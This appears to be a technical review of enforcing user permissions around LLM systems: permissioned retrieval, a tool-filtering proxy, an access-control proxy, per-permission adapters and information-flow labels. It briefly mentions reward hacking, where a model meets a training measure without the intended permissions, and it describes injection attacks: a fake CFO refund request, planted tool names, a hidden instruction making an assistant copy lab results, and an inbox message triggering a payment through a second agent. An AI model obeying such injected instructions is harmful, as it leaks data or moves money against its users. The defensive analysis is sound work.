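Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, give a formal definition of permissioned document search. They divide the stored documents into security domains, each a collection of records that require the same credentials. The application logs the user in and looks up $S_u$, the set of domains that user may read. The search software may then return a passage $c$ only if

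$$c \in \bigcup_{s \in S_u} C_s$$

where $C_s$ is the collection of passages in domain $s$. The application keeps $S_u$ to itself, so the user cannot edit it.

When the clerk asks how the patient in bed 12 is doing, the software uses the labels on the documents to search only the appointments and billing records. Neither the software nor the model has to work out which permissions the question requires, a step that models often get wrong.

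The software should apply the filter before it ranks the results. If it fetches the five best matches and then deletes the forbidden ones, the clerk may get nothing even though a permitted document in sixth place has the answer. Documents that mix subjects are harder to filter. If a note contains both an appointment time and a diagnosis, the hospital must either split it or withhold all of it from clerks.

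A database can apply its own permissions to a query that a model has written, as long as the application runs the query under the user's database role. Klisura and colleagues tested policies that PostgreSQL, a common database program, could enforce directly. Their untrained models let through between 5% and 56% of forbidden requests. If the connection used the right role, PostgreSQL would return an error for any query that touched a forbidden table or column. Many applications instead connect through one powerful account for all users, so the database can't apply different permissions to a clerk and a clinician.

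These permissions protect the data but not the quality of the answer. In tests by Fei and colleagues, GPT-5-mini wrongly built queries from permitted columns. A database would still run those queries, and the user would get an answer to a different question.

### A refund request at the tool-filtering proxy

Uppala built a proxy that sits between agents and their registry of tools. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. One of the test requests tells an analytics agent that the user is the chief financial officer and wants an urgent $5,000 refund, whatever the access controls say. The request passes through the proxy like this:

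1. The agent asks the proxy for its list of tools and sends a signed token that names its role, analytics.
2. The proxy verifies the signature and looks the role up in a policy file, which gives the tags that analytics agents may use.
3. The proxy fetches only the tools with those tags and returns them. The payment tool `stripe_create_refund` is not among them.
4. The model reads the user's message and the filtered list, then either picks an analytics tool or makes no call.
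5. If the model writes a call to the refund tool anyway, because it guessed the name or found it in a planted document, the proxy checks the tag again and refuses to pass the call on.

The claim to be the chief financial officer has no effect on steps 1 to 3, because the proxy never reads the user's message. The unauthorised invocation rate was zero on all 200 tasks for all three models. Those 600 runs show that the code worked, but they give no new information about the models, because the models had no forbidden tool to choose.

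The proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to return a list. The registry lookup took 1.4 milliseconds of that, and an unfiltered system would need it in some form too. Verifying the token, finding the role's permissions and filtering the results together took about 0.1 milliseconds. Uppala writes that the proxy adds less than 2 milliseconds per request. That is true of the median, but the slowest 5% of requests took at least 2.5 milliseconds. All these figures come from one machine with no network delay. A model typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds to respond, so the proxy's delay hardly matters.

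The effect on permitted work is less clear. Uppala also used the proxy in the test where models could decline to call a tool. The impossible requests in the table are those the agent's own tools could not satisfy.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted tasks done exactly, all tools visible | 73.6% | 59.3% | 16.4% |
| Permitted tasks done exactly, written list of permitted tools | 77.9% | 60.7% | 19.3% |
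| Permitted tasks done exactly, filtered tools | 82.1% | 48.6% | 18.6% |
| No call on impossible requests, written list | 13% | 35% | 99% |
| No call on impossible requests, filtered tools | 29% | 86% | 99% |

Filtering helped Llama, probably because it had fewer wrong tools to pick from. With filtering, Qwen completed 17 fewer of the 140 permitted tasks than with the written list. The proxy did not deny any of Qwen's permitted calls, so the model must have behaved differently. With the shorter list of tools, Qwen also made far fewer calls on impossible requests, so it may have become less likely to call tools in general.

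Llama still called a tool on 71% of the impossible requests. All of those calls were to permitted tools, so none counts as a violation, but an analytics report doesn't help a user who asked for a refund. Similarly, when Fei and colleagues hid forbidden columns from GPT-5-mini, it built queries from the remaining ones. When a filter removes a forbidden option, the model gets no indication from the filter that the option existed. The application could add a line telling users where to send requests that the agent cannot handle.

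Uppala's threat model excludes a stolen signing key, a malicious tool description planted in the registry, and an agent that hands its task to another agent with broader permissions.

A tool can have several tags, and the proxy returns any tool that shares at least one tag with the agent. A tool that exports payment records for analysis might be tagged both payments and analytics, so an agent with only the analytics tag would get it. The subset rule would withhold the tool because it requires the agent to have all of the tool's tags. Overlap is the right test if a tag means "this department may use the tool", but the subset rule is safer if it means "this tool exposes that department's data".

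As Uppala describes them, neither of the proxy's checks examines a call's arguments. A payments agent is allowed to issue refunds, so the proxy would pass a refund of $5 or $5 million. Surapani and colleagues describe systems that do check arguments. One, Progent, compares every call's tool name and arguments with written rules and can allow the call, block it or substitute something safer. For actions such as payments and deletions, Surapani and colleagues suggest asking a person to approve the specific operation, with its recipient and data shown. They also warn that people who are asked for approval frequently will click through without reading.

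### When the application's own check is missing

If a hospital relies on its records system to check each request, those checks must be correct, and in web applications they often aren't. Broken access control has ranked first on OWASP's list of web application risks since 2021, and a single forgotten check can expose every record of one type.

*BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) describes a proxy that adds the missing ownership check without changing the application. The proxy reads the user's identity from the login token or session store and the object's owner from the application's database. In one example, a logged-in user requests the book *Learn Python*, which belongs to Alice. The request is well formed and has a valid token, and only the database shows that the book belongs to someone else. The proxy looks up the owner, finds that the user is not the owner, and returns an error. Claiming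 ownership in the request would not change the result, because the proxy takes the owner from the database.

Ndebugre tested this on VAmPI, a deliberately vulnerable application. Without protection, VAmPI let 98% of attacks through. A conventional web firewall, which looks for suspicious patterns in requests, blocked 40% of attacks and a quarter of legitimate traffic. BACGUARD's main version, which makes most decisions by fixed rules and uses a language model for the rest, blocked every attack and no legitimate requests.

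A comparison with versions that ask a model about every request shows that BACGUARD had little need for the model. When Qwen2.5-Coder 7B made every decision, the guard blocked all 15 attacks but also half of the 60 legitimate requests. When the rules decided first, the guard using the same model blocked no legitimate requests, and the median decision time fell from 2.9 seconds to 0.7 milliseconds. Ndebugre also gave the rebuilt facts to Open Policy Agent, a standard program for evaluating access policies, and its results matched those of BACGUARD's rules exactly, so the difficult part was getting the facts. Both sets of rules missed one attack, in which the application's response contained another user's data. The language model caught it by reading the response.

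Ownership is often the wrong rule, though. A clinician doesn't own a patient's record, so an owner-only check would deny access to everyone working on the ward. In a set of invented database designs with shared access, such a check blocked three of five legitimate requests. BACGUARD therefore also follows the application's sharing tables, and leaves the decision to the application or a reviewer when the relationships are ambiguous.

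Two attacks got past the first version of the rules. In one, extra slashes in the web address stopped the proxy from recognising the route, so it treated a private page as public. In the other, the request contained the same parameter twice, and the proxy read one copy while the application read the other. Ndebugre fixed both, and none of 180 later variations got through. But when the rules-only version cannot identify a route, it lets the request through by default. An operator protecting medical records would want it to block such requests, even though that would also block some harmless pages.

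BACGUARD can't help if the hospital's assistant uses one account with access to every patient. This kind of check is useful only if the assistant forwards the clerk's own identity.

### A separate adapter for each permission

Filters on documents and tools don't protect restricted data that an operator has used for training. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici warn in *DOMBA* that fine-tuning a model on such data can expose the data to users who aren't allowed to open the original files. One remedy is to train a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, on each collection of data and load only the adapters that the user's permissions cover.

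*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital where a cardiologist and a finance employee both ask what the average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer draws on adapters trained on appointment notes and patient records, while the finance employee's answer draws on adapters trained on payroll and supply spending. The software ranks the adapters by relevance to the question, removes those the user isn't permitted to use, and applies the most relevant of the rest to the base model.

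In tests of the method, models completed web pages from 21 sites, with one adapter per site. The table shows perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| Base model | Best adapter, all available | Best adapter, right one withheld | Two best adapters mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon 7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
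| Llama 2 7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

Withholding the right adapter made the models much worse at completing the restricted pages, as intended. But the last column shows that mixing the two best adapters hurt performance even more on three of the four models, although those two included the right one at least 82% of the time. A user with several permissions may therefore get worse answers than a user with one.

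Data is easier to delete from separate adapters than from a single fine-tuned model. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital retrains only the adapter that was trained on the patient's record. Fleshman and colleagues found that this takes up to 80 times less compute than fine-tuning on everything again. Revoking a user's permission requires no training, because the software stops loading the adapter for that user.

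Jayaraman and colleagues compare three ways to serve users who have several permissions. Activate runs all the user's adapters and averages their effects. Merge combines the adapters' weights into one adapter in advance. Union trains a new adapter for each combination of permissions, using the pooled data. The next table gives the accuracy gap (the difference between accuracy with the right adapters and with the wrong ones) for users with two domains on Llama 3.1 8B.

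| Dataset | Domains | Activate | Merge | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | 3 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 3 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 (news articles) | 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The gaps for Activate and Merge are small mainly because authorised users get worse answers, not because unauthorised users get better ones. Union avoids this, but the number of adapters can double with every new domain. Ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations, 512 of which include any given domain, so deleting one record could mean retraining 512 adapters. Jayaraman and colleagues expect far fewer combinations in practice. An organisation needs at most one adapter for each distinct set of permissions its users hold, and a hospital with thousands of staff might have a few dozen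 such sets.

Merging might improve if researchers understood why adapters interfere with each other. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha et al., 2026) tested whether they interfere because they change the weights in overlapping directions. A merging method designed to respect those directions did no better than plain averaging, but accuracy on the merging test was only about 0.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.2% for Mistral 7B, which makes the two methods hard to compare. *AC-LoRA* (Lazier et al., 2025) instead combines the adapters' responses, weighted by a similarity score, and reports results at least as good as those of the leading methods for mixing adapters.

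*Permissioned LLMs* guarantees that each answer uses only the base model and weights (adapters) trained on domains the user may access. This restricts the weights, but the user may still be able to get facts that a restricted domain contains. The paper used automatic clustering to divide PubMedQA, a collection of medical research questions, into ten domains. The wording of answers was almost as accurate with the wrong adapter as with the right one. An unauthorised user could therefore have got answers about as good as an authorised user's, even though the software enforced the policy perfectly.

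The proposed audit has a related limit, because it can pass a system that leaks records. An auditor logs in as two users with no domains in common, asks the same questions as each, and passes the system if the answers differ by more than a threshold. For accuracy, Jayaraman and colleagues consider a gap above 0.2 sufficient. A system that was 80% accurate for the authorised user and 30% accurate for the other would pass with a gap of 0.5, even if the 30% came from leaked records.

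They also measure how well an auditor can tell which adapter is active, and they treat a high score as evidence of good separation. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues use the same kind of measure but interpret it the opposite way, treating their score of about 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, as evidence that their own adapters lack strict isolation. Whatever the score, isolation in both systems comes from never giving users an adapter they lack permission for. The weak point in the *PermDoRA* design is more likely its shared baseline adapter, because every user gets whatever the operator trains into it.

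### What a measured zero is worth

The best result for instructions alone in Uppala's tests was 4%, from Llama 3.1 8B with a written list of permitted tools. That may look tolerable for a single request. But if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.04$, the chance passes one half at 17 attempts and reaches about 87% at 50.

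Uppala's attempts were not independent, though, because the software always picked the most likely token, so a repeated request should get the same result. The 4% means that Llama failed on eight of the 200 tasks. A user who sent one of the other 192 tasks fifty times would not succeed once. A user who tried 50 different tasks from the list would have about a 90% chance of hitting one of the eight. But those tasks ask for different things, and someone who wants one specific refund needs many different ways of asking for it. Nobody seems to have measured how success varies across rewordings of a single forbidden request.

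The formula can also give too low a figure, because it treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed, and an attacker who reads the refusals can improve. The operator can lower the attacker's chance of success by logging refusals and suspending an account after a few of them, which limits $n$.

A test with no failures does not rule out a small failure rate. The WMDP test that Li and colleagues used has 732 questions. If the true rate of false permits is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $N$ independent trials is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

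$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

For $N = 732$ this is about 0.4%. At that rate, 50 independent attempts would have a nearly one in five chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require about three million trials without a failure, and even then the result would apply only to requests like those in the test.

The tool filter's zero has a different basis. The proxy blocks any call to a tool outside the agent's set, whatever the prompt, so $p = 0$ and the formula gives zero for any $n$. This argument depends on the identity, labels and policy being correct and on the code working as intended. Any of these can fail, as the extra slashes in BACGUARD showed. An attacker can search for such mistakes, and one that can be exploited once can be exploited every time. The operator can search for them too, without a model or sampling, by listing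 every tool that each role can reach and reading the list, whereas it is impossible to list every prompt.

Even with a filter, over-refusal has to be measured statistically, because no proof shows that the written policy matches what the organisation wants. BACGUARD blocked none of 1,732 legitimate requests, and Ndebugre reports an upper limit of 0.22% on its rate of wrongful blocks. (The formula above gives 0.17% because Ndebugre used a different kind of confidence interval.) The requests were scripted, so unusual but legitimate behaviour by real users could raise the rate. The 150 blocked attacks on VAmPI provide little more evidence than five would, because they are five attacks repeated 30 times and a fixed rule gives the same result each time. Ndebugre acknowledges that the intervals measure consistency, not how well the guard would handle new attacks.

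### Where structural enforcement falls short

A filter can withhold only what software handles separately from the model, so it can't withhold knowledge stored in the model's weights, such as the drug doses that the hospital wants to keep from visitors. Adapters don't help, since they protect only what the operator adds. The hospital could screen the assistant's answers or train it to refuse, but both depend on a model or a classifier judging each answer correctly.

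Users can also infer forbidden facts from permitted ones. The clerk may see appointments, and a patient who visits the chemotherapy unit every three weeks almost certainly has cancer. Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old attack on statistical databases. Suppose a manager may see average salaries but not individual ones. If ten employees average £50,000 and nine of them average £48,000, the tenth earns £68,000. A check on each query separately would approve both. An agent makes this easier because its job is to combine information from calendars, emails and records. Possible remedies include a limit on related queries and human approval for sensitive conclusions, but their review of 89 sources lists limits on such aggregation among the main unsolved problems.

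Every filter fails in the same way when the labels are wrong. If someone files a consultation note under appointments, the search software will give it to every clerk who asks a relevant question. Conventional systems have this problem too, but an assistant searches everything the clerk can open, so it will turn up misfiled notes that used to be hard to find in old folders.

A check on each call can approve every step of a harmful sequence. Reading a sensitive file may be fine, and so may sending an email, but not one after the other. The same goes for the confused-deputy attack in which a clerk's hidden instruction makes a clinician's assistant copy laboratory results into the appointments record. Information-flow control deals with this by attaching labels to data and keeping them attached as the data moves. Software would allow a write only if everyone who can read the destination holds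 all the labels on the data:

$$L_{data} \subseteq C_r \quad \text{for every reader } r \text{ of the destination}$$

The laboratory results have the label *labs*. Clerks can read the appointments record but do not hold that label, so the software blocks copying the results into the record, even though the clinician could open both. Labels are hard to track through a language model because, once the model has read the results, anything it writes may depend on them. A cautious system therefore has to label all the model's later output *labs*, and the clinician's assistant could then no longer book an ordinary appointment in the same session. Surapani and colleagues describe designs that reduce this problem by separating planning from the reading of untrusted text, though this makes the systems somewhat less general.

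Delegation between agents causes trouble because permissions can widen along the way. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. A message in the inbox requests a payment. The agent passes this to a second agent that handles finance, without saying that the user had only authorised reading, and the payment service accepts the second agent's valid credential. A safer rule is to give each agent only the permissions that everyone before it in the chain also had:

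$$C_{effective} = C_{user} \cap C_{agent} \cap C_{subagent}$$

For this, the payment service needs a trustworthy record of the whole chain. The permission systems of the large cloud providers can limit which tools an agent may call, but the service at the end of the chain typically receives the agent's identity and not the scope of the user's request. Tokens that each agent signs and narrows before passing them on would provide the record, but these are early proposals. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

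### Infrastructure, the model, or both

Uppala argues that a safety property should not depend on a model's compliance if infrastructure can enforce it, and notes that nobody protects database rows by asking the query engine not to return them. Jayaraman and colleagues similarly find a method that works with high probability unsatisfactory, because in their view access control either holds or it doesn't.

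Other researchers want the model itself to understand permissions. Li and colleagues hold that authorisation belongs in the model's reasoning, because a model otherwise uses whatever it has been given. Klisura and colleagues argue that controlling which data a system returns is no longer enough, because a generative model can also infer and produce things that no database query would have returned. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's weights can't be cleanly divided by permission, because restricted knowledge and general ability are too entangled. That is a good reason not to divide up an existing model, but it is a weaker objection to adapters, which leave the base model unchanged and put the restricted material in new weights.

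The arguments for filtering and for training are strongest for different kinds of information. No one has given a good reason to show a model a patient's record and instruct it not to reveal the contents when software could have left the record out. The case for training is much stronger for drug doses, partial answers, and conclusions drawn from several permitted records, because a filter has nothing to remove in those cases.

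Surapani and colleagues want a trained model to act as a first filter and software outside it to make the final decision. Training reduces the number of forbidden actions that a model proposes, but it can't guarantee that the model will follow the permissions on every input, and it leaves no record of a policy decision for an auditor. They also cite research on reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the measured objective of its training without meeting the intended one. A model that scored well on permission tests might have learned something other than the permissions, so they would leave the final decision to software that training doesn't change.

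Requiring both the model and the software to approve an action can block authorised users. Under this rule, the model cannot cause a leak that the software would have stopped, but it can refuse a clinician whom the software would have let through. A second reviewer would have had much the same effect in the tests by Jing and colleagues. An operator whose software already withholds records from unauthorised users could therefore tell the model to stop checking permissions and answer from whatever it receives.
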